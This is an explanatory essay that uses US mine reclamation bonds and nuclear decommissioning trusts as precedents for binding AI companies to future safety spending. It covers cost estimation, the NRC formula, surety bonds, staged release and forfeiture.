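# Mine reclamation bonds and nuclear decommissioning trusts as precedents for binding future AI safety spending

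## Why promises of later spending fail, and what financial assurance does

Mine reclamation bonds and nuclear decommissioning trusts are forms of financial assurance, an advance arrangement to have money available for a future obligation even if the company responsible cannot or will not pay. Reclamation means restoring mined land and water to the condition the mine's permit requires. Decommissioning means safely removing a closed nuclear plant from service and reducing its radioactivity until the licence can end. Both industries earn their money before they meet their largest safety cost, and US law requires owners to secure the funds long before that cost is due.

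An AI company that promises to shift effort to safety research later, when its systems become dangerous, is making a promise similar to those of mine and nuclear plant operators to pay for cleanup. The company earns revenue first, and by the time it has to pay, it may have strong reasons to spend the money on something else. OpenAI's 2023 pledge of a fifth of its computing power is one example. Decades of rules for mines and nuclear plants show what it takes to make such a promise hold.

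### A mine with no coal left

A surface coal mine stops earning money once the last coal leaves, but its operator still has to restore the land. To reach the seam, the operator cleared the vegetation, set the topsoil aside and blasted the overlying rock into loose spoil. GAO's *Coal Mine Reclamation* (2018), a review by the audit office of the US Congress, lists the remaining duties. The operator must fill and grade the pit back to roughly its original contour, remove the cliffs and spoil piles, replant, and show that the planting has held for five years, or ten in dry country. Water running off exposed minerals may need treatment for much longer. Because this work brings in no income, an owner who considers only future income and costs does best by walking away.

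The same owner may have promised reclamation sincerely. At the permit stage the promise was worth making, because without it there would have been no permit and no coal. Economists call a plan time-inconsistent when it is best for its maker at the time it is announced but not when the time comes to carry it out. The classic statement of the problem, Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), concerns governments. In its two-period version, people act in the first period partly on what they expect the government to do in the second, and a good plan takes that influence into account. By the second period, the first-period actions are fixed, so a government that chooses afresh ignores that influence. The fresh choice matches the plan only if later policy had no effect on earlier conduct, or if that effect did not matter. Patents are one of the paper's examples. The prospect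 of a patent draws money into invention, but once the invention exists, the efficient course is to let everyone copy it.

A mining permit resembles the invention in Kydland and Prescott's patent example. Once the regulator has granted the permit and the company has sold the coal, the company already has what it wanted from promising to reclaim the land. The problem is, if anything, plainer for the mine, because its owner wants profit while Kydland and Prescott's planner is benevolent. They also point out that a planner who abandons the plan need not be short-sighted. Sincerity and foresight when a promise is made therefore do not ensure that it will be kept.

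Their other example applies to the public's side of the bargain. A government would prefer that nobody build on a flood plain, but if houses stand there, it will build levees. People who know this build the houses. Similarly, a government has good reason to pay for cleaning up an abandoned pit that poisons a river, and a mining company can predict this.

### Why fines and lawsuits come too late

Punishing an owner who leaves, whether by a fine or a court judgment, restores the missing incentive only if the owner still has something to lose. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) shows that a party with assets of $30,000 treats an accident that brings liability of $100,000 exactly as it treats one that brings liability of $30,000, since it loses $30,000 either way. A party with too few assets to pay what it owes is called judgment-proof, and the threat of liability deters it too little.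 Shavell also imagines an electric utility worth $100 million that builds a reactor capable of causing losses in the billions, just because its own loss is limited to $100 million.

A party with assets *y* that might cause harm *h* chooses its level of care *x*, measured by its cost, to minimise *x* + *p*(*x*) × min(*y*, *h*), where *p*(*x*) is the probability of harm. The socially optimal level of care minimises *x* + *p*(*x*) × *h*. In an example from *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005), someone with $100,000 who could cause $1 million of harm gains only $100 from cutting the risk by a tenth of a percentage point, although this reduces expected harm by $1,000.

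Unlike the cost of an accident, the cost of reclamation is close to certain and known in advance. This makes the problem worse, because the owner has years to shed assets before it must pay. Boyd (2001), in *Financial Responsibility for Environmental Obligations*, describes how a firm can avoid retaining earnings, sell its assets piecemeal, or dissolve before the obligation falls due. It can also pass the obligation to a financially weaker firm. In US oil and gas, Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, found that low-revenue wells are especially likely to pass to lower-revenue firms. The transferred wells go on to produce similar amounts, but their new owners are less likely to plug them (seal them at the end of their lives). Plugging typically costs $20,000 to $180,000 a well, according to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas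 Wells*. Some sales may happen because buyers can run old wells more cheaply, but the drop in plugging is what the judgment-proof problem predicts.

The regulator's threat of enforcement is also time-inconsistent. Federal officials told GAO that it can be hard to make a struggling operator finish reclamation, or pay more towards it, without driving the operator out of business or into bankruptcy. The company knows that leniency may be the regulator's best course when the company is weakest.

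### The incentive condition

Financial assurance changes the sum the owner does on the last day. Call the cost of the clean-up C. Before mining starts, the company posts a returnable bond B. Let R stand for everything else it would lose by defaulting, such as future permits and its reputation. If the company does the work, it spends C and gets the bond back. If it defaults, it spends nothing on the work but loses B and R. It therefore does the work if

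C ≤ B + R.

Suppose C is 100 and R is 20. Without a bond, leaving costs the company 20 and saves it 100, so it leaves. A bond of 80 makes leaving cost as much as doing the work, and a larger bond makes doing the work cheaper. If the regulator accepts a bond of only 40, leaving costs the company 60 and the work costs 100. The company saves 40 by leaving, and the regulator has 40 towards a job that costs at least 100.

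R can fall towards zero just when the condition has to hold. A company with ten other mines needs its next permit, but one closing its last mine needs no permits and may have little use for a good name. When R is near zero, B must cover nearly all of C. Fines have a similar weakness because they add to the right-hand side only what the company can pay. If it has 10 left, a fine of 500 adds 10. A bond avoids this limit because the company commits the money, or finds a guarantor to commit it, while it still has a business to protect.

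B also deters the company only to the extent that the company itself bears the loss. If an outside guarantor pays and the company owes the guarantor nothing, the company has lost little. Surety agreements, unlike ordinary insurance, leave the operator ultimately responsible for reclamation (Tawil 2003, *Bonding for Reclaiming Federal Lands*, a paper for the Congressional Budget Office).

Good evidence shows that financial assurance changes how firms behave. In 2001 Texas required oil and gas drillers to buy private insurance against damage beyond their own assets. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, found that among small firms the rule substantially improved environmental outcomes and reduced production. Most of that production moved to larger firms with better records. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), a summary of the study, adds that small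 drillers' violations of water-protection rules fell noticeably, while those of large drillers did not change meaningfully, and that the small firms with the worst records left the market. This contrast fits the theory, since large firms already had assets at stake and the rule should have changed little for them. However, this evidence concerns pollution during operation and bears only indirectly on work at the end of a site's life.

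### Making the company act, and paying someone else to act

The condition assumes a company that can afford the work and is deciding whether to do it. A bankrupt company may have no such choice. Assurance then has to pay for somebody else to do the work, and the sum this requires can differ from the sum needed to deter a solvent company from skipping it. White, Doole and colleagues (2012) call these two aims the "surety target" (money for the work if the firm fails) and the "incentive target" (timely work by the firm itself) in *Optimal environmental policy design for mine rehabilitation and pollution*.

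Cleaning up a site usually costs a regulator more than it would cost the operator, because the regulator has to bring in contractors and machinery that the operator already had there. In their case study of an Australian mineral-sands firm, White and colleagues assume that the work costs the regulator 30 per cent more.

| Bond (B) | Company's loss from default (B + R, with R = 20) | Cheaper course for a solvent company (C = 100) | Shortfall if the regulator does the work for 130 |
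|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | Walk away | 130 |
| 40 | 60 | Walk away | 90 |
| 80 | 100 | Level | 50 |
| 100 | 120 | Do the work | 30 |
| 130 | 150 | Do the work | 0 |

A bond of 100 would thus keep every solvent company to its promise and still leave the public short whenever a company failed.

Coal bonds in the United States have a mixed record of covering reclamation costs. Between July 2007 and June 2016, operators forfeited more than 450 bonds, meaning that regulators collected them after the operators failed to do the work. GAO reports that, excluding bonds that shared funds were meant to top up, the money covered the required reclamation in about 52 per cent of cases and fell short in about 22 per cent. In the rest, regulators did not yet know whether it would be enough. One Utah mine shows why it matters when the money is deposited. The mine stopped work in 2012, and its operator filed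 for bankruptcy in 2013. In 2014 the state recalculated the cost and asked for about $195,000 on top of the $445,000 bond it already held. It never received the extra money. The state collected the original bond in 2017, and an official expected it to be enough after all.

Bonds are weaker at making a company act promptly. White and colleagues assume in their model that a firm pays an annual charge of 2.5 per cent on its bond and has a discount rate of 5 per cent. If a fully bonded reclamation job costs 100, delaying it for a year saves the firm roughly 5 and adds 2.50 in bond charges, so the firm waits, and it faces the same choice the next year. They propose an annual tax on land the firm has damaged and not yet restored, with a bond to cover insolvency.

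### The parties and the instruments

Three parties take part. The company owes the work. The regulator sets the sum, inspects the site and decides on forfeiture or on bond release, the return of the bond, often in stages, once inspected work meets the standard. A guarantor stands behind the company's promise, or a trustee holds its money. The instruments differ mainly in who that outside party is, and in whether there is one at all:

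- A surety bond is a guarantee by an outside company, which charges the operator a premium, to pay or do the work if the operator defaults.
- A collateral bond consists of cash, securities, a letter of credit (a bank's undertaking to pay) or other assets that the operator pledges to the regulator.
- A self-bond is a company's own promise to pay for reclamation, which the regulator accepts on the strength of the company's finances and without outside collateral, a practice that came under scrutiny after the coal bankruptcies of 2015 and 2016.
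- A parent company guarantee is a promise to pay by the owner of the licensed company, which the regulator accepts if the owner passes a financial test.
- A bond pool is a shared fund, fed by fees from many operators, that covers what an individual operator's bond does not.
- An external sinking fund is a fund outside the company's control that regular payments build up until it covers a future cost.
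- A segregated trust is money that an independent trustee holds for one purpose, apart from the company's own assets.

Boyd argues that outside guarantors such as insurers, sureties and banks monitor their clients' environmental risks because their own capital is at stake, and can charge careless firms more or turn them away. But Shavell shows that when insurers cannot observe how much care a firm takes, compulsory cover tends to weaken the firm's incentive to take care, because the insurer bears the loss and the premium does not reward precaution. Companies also need some protection, because a regulator may be tempted to collect the money from a firm that has complied, which White and colleagues list among the drawbacks of bonds.

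The main economic objection to financial assurance is that it shuts out some worthwhile operators. Shavell points out that some activities are worth more than the harm they cause, yet the people who would carry them out cannot put up the money beforehand, sometimes because the profit arrives only later. This objection is weaker for mine reclamation than for accident risk, because a mine whose coal will not pay for its reclamation was not worth opening. But even a worthwhile mine can struggle to fund a bond before it earns a profit, and the bond ties up capital that the firm could otherwise use or borrow against. Davis and Yang (2021), in *Why don’t environmental bonds fully cover reclamation costs?*, show that a government seeking to maximise its revenue may reasonably ask for less than the full cost of reclamation.

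Gradual funding eases the burden on operators, but Tawil observes that if an operator defaults before its trust is full, part of the obligation goes unfunded. Corporate guarantees and bond pools likewise cost operators less than surety bonds but leave more of the risk with the public. Financial assurance also does not replace the underlying law, which must still set standards such as how clean the water should be. Gerard (2000), in *The law and economics of reclamation bonds*, treats bonds as a way to enforce standards and as a complement to liability rules.

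### From abandoned coal land to compulsory funds

Boyd notes that California required bonds for plugging oil wells as early as 1931. Coal mining had no national requirement until the Surface Mining Control and Reclamation Act of 1977, which makes operators provide financial assurance for reclamation. By then companies had left a great deal of land with little or no restoration. The Act set up a fund for those older sites, partly from fees on current coal production, so active mining companies have been helping to pay for land that others abandoned. GAO reported that the programme had spent about $3.9 billion on abandoned mine land by 30 September 2017, and that at least $10.2 billion of work remained at coal mines abandoned before the Act. Those figures show the cost of having neither a federal duty to reclaim nor a bond to secure it. Because the Act introduced both together, the figures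 do not show how much the bond adds by itself.

Financial assurance took longer to become a requirement for nuclear power, and for a while the rules loosened. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors, used to require applicants to show that they had, or could reasonably expect to obtain, the money to shut a plant permanently and keep it safe. It dropped the requirement in March 1982 and asked instead for insurance against damage at the site. *Funding Nuclear Power Plant Decommissioning* (Burns, Henderson and colleagues, 1982) reports that the NRC made the change because it had found no demonstrable link between a utility's finances and public safety. The study, written for state utility regulators, explains that a utility could at that time fund decommissioning before start-up, build up a fund inside or outside the company over the plant's working life, or find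 the money at the end. In 1988 the NRC reversed course and required the owners of commercial reactors to secure the cost in advance.

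## How the required sum is estimated and revised

Regulators have to set the size of a bond or trust years before anybody does the work it pays for. US coal regulators estimate the cost of carrying out each mine's reclamation plan. The NRC uses a formula that starts from the 1986 cost of dismantling a reference reactor and adjusts it for changes in wages, energy prices and the price of burying radioactive waste. Both methods provide for regular revision, because the site and the prices will change over the decades before the money is needed.

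### Pricing a mine's reclamation plan

An operator applying for a coal permit must submit a plan for how and when it will restore the land. In most coal states the regulator is a state agency, and elsewhere it is the federal Office of Surface Mining Reclamation and Enforcement (OSMRE). The regulator approves the plan, estimates the cost of completing it, and asks for financial assurance of that amount. The money has to be enough for the regulator to finish the job itself, so the estimate must include the cost of bringing in equipment. GAO describes two cases in which the estimates left out this cost.

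The regulator must adjust the bond amount when the area requiring coverage changes or when the cost of future reclamation changes. OSMRE and four of the six state agencies that GAO interviewed generally review the amount at least every two and a half years, or when a change in the mining plan may affect the cost. Wyoming reviews it every year. Pennsylvania reviews it when renewing a permit after five years, with an optional review halfway through.

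These reviews both raise and lower the required sum. In 2017 Wyoming cut the requirement for one mine by almost $35 million because fuel had become much cheaper and the mine could share equipment with a neighbour. On Navajo land, OSMRE asked an operator for another $5.7 million, partly to account for inflation and partly to cover the cost of moving equipment and other items that the operator had left out of its calculation and OSMRE had missed. The operator provided the money. In Tennessee, a federal inspection found that an operator had regraded part of a mine too steeply, and OSMRE set the extra assurance for redoing the slope at $272,000.

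Raising the required sum works only if the operator can still pay. The Utah operator that never provided its extra $195,000 had already filed for bankruptcy when the state asked for the money. The state was updating an old estimate to current prices, so an earlier review might have secured at least part of the money while the mine still had coal to sell.

Regular reviews also do little good if the method is wrong. In 2010 OSMRE examined 23 states, and in 10 of them it could not establish that the assurance was adequate for every permit it sampled. Pennsylvania had not based its figures on the actual size of the pits. Kentucky's method omitted the cost of moving equipment, among other things, so a review by that method would have repeated the error. Pennsylvania agreed in August 2014 to recalculate, and by February 2017 it had obtained the additional assurance for all but two mines. Kentucky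 proposed changes that OSMRE judged too small, and in 2012 OSMRE began to withdraw the state's authority over this part of its programme. Kentucky then raised its minimum amounts and required a review every two years.

### The reactor formula

The NRC's minimum depends on the type of reactor and its thermal power, which is the heat it produces, in megawatts. In a pressurised-water reactor, the water that passes through the core stays under pressure and heats a separate circuit that makes the steam. A boiling-water reactor makes steam in the core and sends it to the turbine, so the turbine building also becomes contaminated and there is more waste to remove. The rule, 10 CFR 50.75(c), gives these base amounts in millions of 1986 dollars, where *P* is thermal power:

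| Thermal power | Pressurised-water reactor | Boiling-water reactor |
|---|---|---|
| 3,400 MW or more | 105 | 135 |
| 1,200 to 3,400 MW | 75 + 0.0088*P* | 104 + 0.009*P* |
| Below 1,200 MW | 85.56 (as for 1,200 MW) | 114.8 (as for 1,200 MW) |

The required amounts for nuclear decommissioning are based on engineering studies of one reference plant for each reactor type, which Pacific Northwest Laboratory completed in 1978 and 1980 and later updated to 1986 prices. The laboratory listed the components to remove, the labour and equipment needed, and the volume and radioactivity of the waste, then added 25 per cent to the cost estimate as a contingency. A formula like this needs a reference job that engineers can price, and safety research at an AI company does not yet have one.

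To bring the base amount up to date, the owner multiplies it by an adjustment factor:

0.65*L* + 0.13*E* + 0.22*B*

*L* is the growth since January 1986 in the cost of labour, materials and services, *E* the growth in the cost of energy and waste transport, and *B* the growth in the cost of waste burial. (This *B* is not the bond in the incentive condition.) Each weight is that category's share of the 1986 cost. Burial made up 22 per cent for both reference plants. The other two shares differed slightly between the plants, so the NRC averaged them.

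*Report on Waste Burial Charges* (Short and Toyooka, 2025) gives the current factors. It is Revision 20 of NUREG-1307, the NRC's guide to the formula. The numbers below come from the draft the NRC released for comment in November 2024, but the percentage changes in burial costs are the same in the final edition.

Take a pressurised-water reactor of 3,400 MW in the Midwest, in a state without access to a regional burial site of its own. Most US reactors are in this position as regards waste: 71 of the 93 operating in 2023 used the burial factor for such states. Short and Toyooka obtain *L* from a federal index of regional employment costs. For the Midwest, the index stood at 2.08 times its 1986 level in December 2005 and had risen by a further 60.7 per cent by early 2024, which gives 2.08 × 1.607 = 3.34. For *E* they combine industrial electricity, at 2.629 times its 1986 price, with fuel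 oil, at 4.400 times:

0.58 × 2.629 + 0.42 × 4.400 = 3.373

*B* is calculated by pricing each item on the reference plant's waste list, from the reactor vessel to used filters, at current disposal charges. The total is 12.405 times the 1986 cost.

| Component | Weight | Growth since 1986 | Weight × growth | Cost, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour, materials and services | 0.65 | 3.34 | 2.171 | 228 |
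| Energy and waste transport | 0.13 | 3.373 | 0.438 | 46 |
| Waste burial | 0.22 | 12.405 | 2.729 | 287 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 5.339 | 561 |

The owner must therefore show how it will secure at least $561 million. For a boiling-water reactor of the same size in the same region, the minimum is $700 million.

Burial was less than a quarter of the cost in 1986 and is now about half, so the minimum has become very sensitive to what a few disposal companies charge. For reactors like this one, the guide bases its price for the least radioactive class of waste, which makes up most of the volume, on a quotation from the operator of a single site in Utah. That operator's charges fell between 2022 and 2024, and the burial factor fell from 13.711 to 12.405. The lower factor alone cut the minimum for a large pressurised-water reactor by about $30 million. In its notice issuing the *Report on Waste Burial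 Charges* (2025), the NRC said the lower charges would probably make minimum amounts lower, on average, than the amounts owners had reported in 2023.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula covers only the radiological part of decommissioning. It excludes removing and disposing of spent fuel and demolishing buildings that are not radioactive. It also assumes that the owner uses its operating budget to dispose of waste from everyday operations. Short and Toyooka warn that some plants may have to store this waste on site because their regional group of states has no burial site. The stored volume can become significant at a plant that runs beyond 40 years, and a fund sized by the formula would hold no money for it.

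Some of the formula's assumptions tend to make its estimate too high. The Utah prices include no volume discounts, which Short and Toyooka say can be substantial. Since 2000 the NRC has also allowed several owners to send very slightly radioactive rubble to hazardous-waste sites and, in a few cases, to municipal landfills. This may cost less than using a licensed burial site, but the formula does not yet count the savings.

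An owner may instead submit an estimate for its own site, but only if the total is no lower than the formula amount. Owners of only four of the 93 reactors reported such estimates in 2023. Owners have little reason to do so early, since a lower estimate doesn't reduce the required sum and a higher one shows that they need more money. According to the NRC's *Draft Supporting Statement for 10 CFR Part 50 Decommissioning*, owners must report on their funds at least every two years, and every year once a plant is within five years of closing. About five years before the planned closure, they must also submit a preliminary cost estimate that accounts for the main factors affecting the cost at that plant, with a plan for adjusting the funding if necessary.

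The formula fits small reactors badly because it treats any reactor below 1,200 MW as a 1,200 MW reactor. In the Midwest example, the licensee of a 120 MW pressurised-water reactor would have to secure about $457 million. Short and Toyooka do not expect the formula to apply directly to small modular or advanced reactors, whose designs differ greatly from the two reference plants.

In March 2026 the NRC issued Part 53, a separate set of licensing rules meant to accommodate newer reactor technologies. Its section in the eCFR, *Financial assurance for decommissioning*, requires the applicant to base the sum on a cost estimate for its own site. The NRC must approve the amount, and the owner must adjust it every year. This brings reactors closer to the practice for coal mines. A site-specific estimate can include features that a general formula misses, but the company that has to provide the money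 also prepares the first estimate, so the regulator has to be able to find what is missing from it.

### How close the estimates have come

The best test of a cost estimate for coal mine reclamation is forfeiture of the bond, because the regulator then has to pay for the work. Among the forfeited coal bonds that GAO counted, the money covered the work in about 70 per cent of the cases with a known result. Regulators did not yet know the result in about a quarter of all cases, so the final share could be from 52 to 78 per cent.

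The figures are a limited measure of accuracy. GAO did not ask how large the shortfalls were, so a bond that fell short by 2 per cent counts the same as one that fell short by 80. It also counted assurances rather than mines, and some mines had more than one. Most of the forfeitures came from Kentucky, Pennsylvania and West Virginia, which have many small mines whose operators may have little money. The record may therefore be less informative about large mines in the West. OSMRE had also found the methods of two of the three states inadequate.

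Officials gave GAO two reasons why an assurance might fall short. Some operators had not mined in the way the approved plan described, so the regulator had based the amount on different reclamation work from what the mine ended up needing. At other mines, water became polluted in a way nobody had considered when the regulator set the amount. More frequent inspection can deal with the first problem. In Pennsylvania, for example, OSMRE found in 2015 that a mine's water treatment system had no assurance at all, and the state ordered the operator to post it within seven days.

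Reactor owners have no comparable record of forfeitures, but the formula can be checked against more detailed, site-specific estimates. *Nuclear Regulation* (GAO, 2012) compared the two for 12 reactors. The formula produced 57 to 76 per cent of the site-specific estimate for five of them and 84 to 103 per cent for the other seven. If the Midwest reactor above were like the worst case in that sample, a site-specific estimate would come to about $980 million, against the formula's minimum of $561 million. NRC officials told GAO that the formula was meant to capture the bulk of the cost, but the agency had not defined "the bulk".

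Twelve reactors are a small sample, and a site-specific estimate is also a forecast. But most of the errors were in the same direction, and some were larger than the 25 per cent contingency in the original studies. A minimum that is too low does less harm if the owner learns the true figure while the plant still has years of revenue ahead. The NRC's timetable relies on those years of revenue, but a plant may close unexpectedly and lose them.

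### Water treatment without an end date

Unlike filling a pit or dismantling a reactor, treating polluted mine water may never end. When mining exposes certain minerals to air and water, they can produce acid that carries metals into streams, and the reaction may go on for centuries.

Coal law forbids regulators from approving a mine that they expect to cause long-term water pollution, so the first estimate for every approved mine includes no money for long-term treatment. If such pollution later appears, the regulator must raise the required sum. Federal officials told GAO that treatment costs may arise late in a mine's life, when the operator may be unable to pay them.

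The bonds for the Zortman and Landusky gold mines in Montana covered water treatment only for a fixed period, but the water will need treatment indefinitely. Pegasus Gold opened the mines in 1979 near the Fort Belknap Reservation. Mining exposed rock containing sulphides to air and water, and the resulting acidic drainage polluted streams that flow from the mountains. In 1996 the company settled lawsuits over the pollution and agreed to treat the water. It filed for bankruptcy in January 1998, and Montana and the federal Bureau of Land Management took over the site. The state has had to put public money into a trust to fund treatment after the period covered by the bonds.

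The arithmetic explains why one estimate at the start cannot settle such a cost. If treatment costs *A* a year in constant prices and the fund earns a return of *r* above inflation, a fund that pays for treatment forever must hold

*S* = *A* / *r*.

Suppose treatment costs $2 million a year indefinitely. The fund needs $50 million at a real return of 4 per cent, $100 million at 2 per cent and $200 million at 1 per cent. Engineers could agree on every detail of the treatment plant and still not know which sum is right, because that depends on the return. Part 53 generally limits reactor owners to assuming a real return of 2 per cent on money they have set aside, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the rule, *Methods for providing financial assurance for decommissioning*.

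The time horizon matters just as much. At a real return of 2 per cent, about $45 million pays for 30 years of treatment, while permanent treatment needs $100 million. If the cost of treatment rises faster than other prices by a rate *g* each year, the formula for the permanent fund becomes *A* / (*r* − *g*). With *g* at 1 per cent, the required fund doubles to $200 million.

Regular revision could correct such errors if someone remained to pay. At a working mine, the regulator can compare the assumed return and treatment cost with the real ones every few years and ask the operator for the difference. After a bankruptcy, the regulator can no longer collect more from the operator, so the public covers any later shortfall. Surety companies are also reluctant to take on the risk. The Interstate Mining Compact Commission, which represents state mining regulators, told GAO that surety bonds are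 designed for shorter obligations with a clear end. Pennsylvania therefore lets operators set up trust funds for long-term treatment, and OSMRE allows them in Tennessee, where it runs the coal programme itself. A trust that earns income suits a yearly bill better than a single payment does, but its founders still have to choose values for *A* and *r*.

### Who wants a low figure, and what a high one costs

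The operator has the most obvious interest in a low estimate. White and colleagues assume an annual bond charge of 2.5 per cent in their model, and at that rate Wyoming's $35 million reduction would save the mine $875,000 a year. The operator also knows the site best and often supplies the first calculation. The omission on Navajo land was inadvertent, but it favoured the operator, and the regulator missed it.

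Regulators may also accept a low estimate because they fear bankrupting a weak operator or want the revenue that Davis and Yang consider. The people who will live near the site or pay taxes decades later would gain most from a high estimate, but they have little part in calculating it.

Changing a definition can also lower the required sum. *Wyoming Regulatory Program*, a notice that OSMRE published in the Federal Register in April 2026, describes Wyoming's proposal to treat a fall in the volume of material needed to fill a mine's final pit as a "bond adjustment" instead of a "bond release". An adjustment needs only a new estimate, whereas a release depends on finished work that an inspector has checked. The change would be harmless where the pit is smaller than the one the original bond was based on, but risky if the new volume rested on an optimistic plan.

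The reactor formula leaves less room for argument because its weights and price indices are public and the same for everyone, but owners can choose which disposal route to use for the burial factor. For a large pressurised-water reactor in New Jersey or Connecticut, the formula gives about $585 million if most of the waste goes to Utah and about $1.19 billion if all of it goes to the South Carolina site that serves those states. None of the pressurised-water reactors that used the formula in 2023 used the more expensive option. That is reasonable while the Utah site is open and cheap, but the fund could fall short if the site closes or raises its prices.

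Setting the sum too high also does harm, because it ties up more capital than the work requires and could stop a worthwhile mine or reactor from opening. A solvent company that does the work will eventually get an excessive bond back, so its loss is the yearly charge for holding it. If the bond is too small and the company defaults, the public pays the shortfall. This difference favours erring on the high side, within limits. A small reactor that must secure $457 million because of a rule written for large ones may never be built.

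The NRC is now trying to remove that obstacle. In July it proposed a package of licensing changes (NRC, 2026) that would let certain applicants for new reactors use an estimate for their own design even if it is lower than the formula amount, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026). The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said that the package as a whole "strips out rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism". Nuclear News' *NRC shares more on reactor licensing proposed rule at virtual Q&A* (2026) reports that in August the agency expected to post the final rule in December. The case for the change is strong where a reactor is much smaller than the reference plants. The drawback is that the applicant would no longer face a fixed floor, and for a new design the NRC would have no dismantled plant of the same kind to check the applicant's figure against.

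## Surety bonds, collateral and bond pools in mining

Once the regulator has set the sum, the operator must pledge its own assets or find a third party to guarantee it. Most coal operators pay a surety company to do so. GAO found that surety bonds made up about 76 per cent of the $10.2 billion in assurance that US coal regulators held in 2017. Collateral bonds made up about 12 per cent, as did self-bonds, which have no outside backing. Texas held four-fifths of the collateral. In West Virginia, the surety share rose from 83 per cent in 2017 to about 97 per cent in 2021, partly because the state stopped accepting self-bonds.

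A surety bond costs the operator a yearly premium and leaves most of its capital free. At 2.5 per cent, a $10 million bond costs $250,000 a year, whereas a cash deposit would lock up the whole $10 million. But if the operator's finances fail, the public has to rely on the surety's ability to pay.

### From the permit to the last release

A coal operator must post its bond before it can get a permit. Federal rules for hardrock mining, oil and gas, and wind and solar power also generally require financial assurance before work begins, according to GAO's *Financial Assurances for Reclamation* (2016). The regulator can insist on the assurance at that point because the company still needs its approval.

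The operator first has to persuade a surety to issue the bond. According to *Reclamation Bonds*, a chapter for surety lawyers (Early, Gorton and colleagues, 2022), underwriters prefer a mine with at least 10 to 15 years of coal left. They ask whether customers have signed long-term contracts, how much the company owes, whether it has broken environmental rules and whether the local rock is likely to pollute water. They also check whether the company restores land as it mines. A mine that leaves most of this work until the coal is gone is a much higher risk, because by then the income from sales has stopped.

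If the surety agrees, it treats the bond much as a bank treats a loan. It usually takes some collateral, and the operator signs an indemnity agreement, promising to repay whatever the surety pays out. Unlike an insurer, which expects some losses, a surety sets its terms expecting none.

The indemnity agreement preserves the operator's full incentive to reclaim the mine only while the operator can repay the surety. Suppose the bond is 100 and the surety holds 30 in collateral. A solvent operator that defaults owes the surety the full 100, so the bond deters it as strongly as a cash deposit would. An operator with no other assets loses only the 30, and the surety bears the other 70. The regulator is due 100 in both cases, so a surety bond can still protect the public when it deters the operator less.

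Federal coal rules bar a surety from cancelling a bond during its term. Otherwise, a surety could withdraw as soon as its client got into trouble, which is when the public needs the bond. Indemnity agreements often let the surety demand more collateral, but Early and colleagues warn that once an operator's problems are obvious, the operator may have none to give, or a bankruptcy court may reverse the transfer. The surety's best protection is therefore to choose its clients carefully at the start.

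While the mine operates, the regulator must average one partial inspection a month and one complete inspection a quarter. In a complete inspection, OSMRE checks that the operator is following the approved plan, because the bond amount is based on the operator doing so.

To get its bond back, the operator applies for release, the public has a chance to comment, and an inspector visits the site. Coal regulators release the money in stages. For a $10 million bond, the usual percentages and a 2.5 per cent annual charge give these figures:

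| Stage | Work complete | Released | Still held | Annual charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None | $0 | $10 million | $250,000 |
| Phase I | Pit filled, land regraded, topsoil replaced, drainage controlled | $6 million | $4 million | $100,000 |
| Phase II | New vegetation established | About $2.5 million | About $1.5 million | About $37,500 |
| Final | Whole plan complete, usually after 5 years of successful planting, or 10 in dry country | About $1.5 million | $0 | $0 |

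Staged release gives the operator a reason to finish the reclamation, because each completed stage cuts its costs and frees collateral. This incentive works as long as the money still held exceeds the cost of the remaining work. If regulators release $6 million of a $10 million bond after Phase I, and polluted water then appears that will cost $8 million to treat, the remaining $4 million will not be enough to stop a company with no other mines from abandoning the site. Regulators can refuse the final release until the operator has arranged separate funding for the water treatment, but they can no longer withhold the first $6 million.

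Hardrock mines on federal land have a similar schedule, under which operators can recover up to 60 per cent of the bond after filling and regrading. In practice, they often keep the whole site disturbed until the ore runs out, so the full bond stays in place until closure. Phased release suits coal mining because strip mine operators can fill one cut while digging the next.

### Default and the surety's choice

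If the operator stops doing the work, the regulator notifies the operator and the surety that it intends to collect the bond, and explains how they can avoid this. Under the federal coal law they have 30 days to appeal. Early and colleagues report that many sureties have lost much of their bargaining power by missing the deadline, because they handled the notice like a claim on an ordinary construction bond.

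The surety can pay the bond or offer to take on the work. The regulator may accept the offer if the surety shows that it can complete the approved plan, which it might do by hiring a contractor or financing the mining company to carry on. Its choice depends mostly on how much the remaining work would cost compared with the bond. If the bond is 100 and the remaining work would cost 60, the surety saves 40 by doing the work, but if the work would cost 150, it does better to pay the 100. Regulators can thus expect sureties to take over sites where the bond more than covers the remaining work, and to leave them the sites where the bond is too small.

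Sureties are even warier of sites with polluted water. A surety that takes over a site risks becoming legally responsible for its discharges, and that liability could outlast the bond. Early and colleagues think careful investigation and a well-drafted agreement can avoid most of this risk.

When the surety pays cash, the regulator has to organise the work, which can take years. The West Virginia Legislative Auditor's *Special Reclamation Funds Report* (2021) covered 512 forfeited permits on which the state had finished restoring the land. The median wait before work began was 67 months, although state rules allowed 180 days. The state had become much faster since 2015, but it had not started work on another 36 sites forfeited before August 2018.

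A forfeited bond can also keep the people who ran the company from getting new permits. OSMRE keeps a database that links permit applicants to past violations and forfeited bonds, and it blocks applicants with unresolved links. This penalty is part of *R* in the incentive condition, so it hardly matters to an owner leaving the industry.

### Weak sureties and concentrated ones

A surety has the incentive to monitor that Boyd describes, and it also has knowledge of the coal market that regulators often lack. GAO has rated the financial risk to government from surety bonds as low to moderate compared with other forms of assurance. But the surety makes its main assessment before it issues the bond. If a mine's parent company changes hands without a formal permit transfer, the surety can end up backing owners it never assessed.

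A surety bond is also worth no more than the surety can pay. GAO reports that Alabama held $760,000 in bonds on four mines from a surety that failed, and had collected only $127,000 by May 2017. Alaska had collected nothing on a $150,000 bond because the surety had gone bankrupt.

After the Frontier Insurance Company became insolvent, West Virginia decided in 2001 to accept new bonds only from sureties on the US Treasury's approved list. The state's environmental department had concluded that it lacked the expertise to examine sureties' finances itself, as the Treasury does for companies that guarantee federal contracts. By 2005 coal operators wanted more bonds than the available sureties would provide, so an emergency rule let unlisted companies issue bonds for four years while they sought approval.

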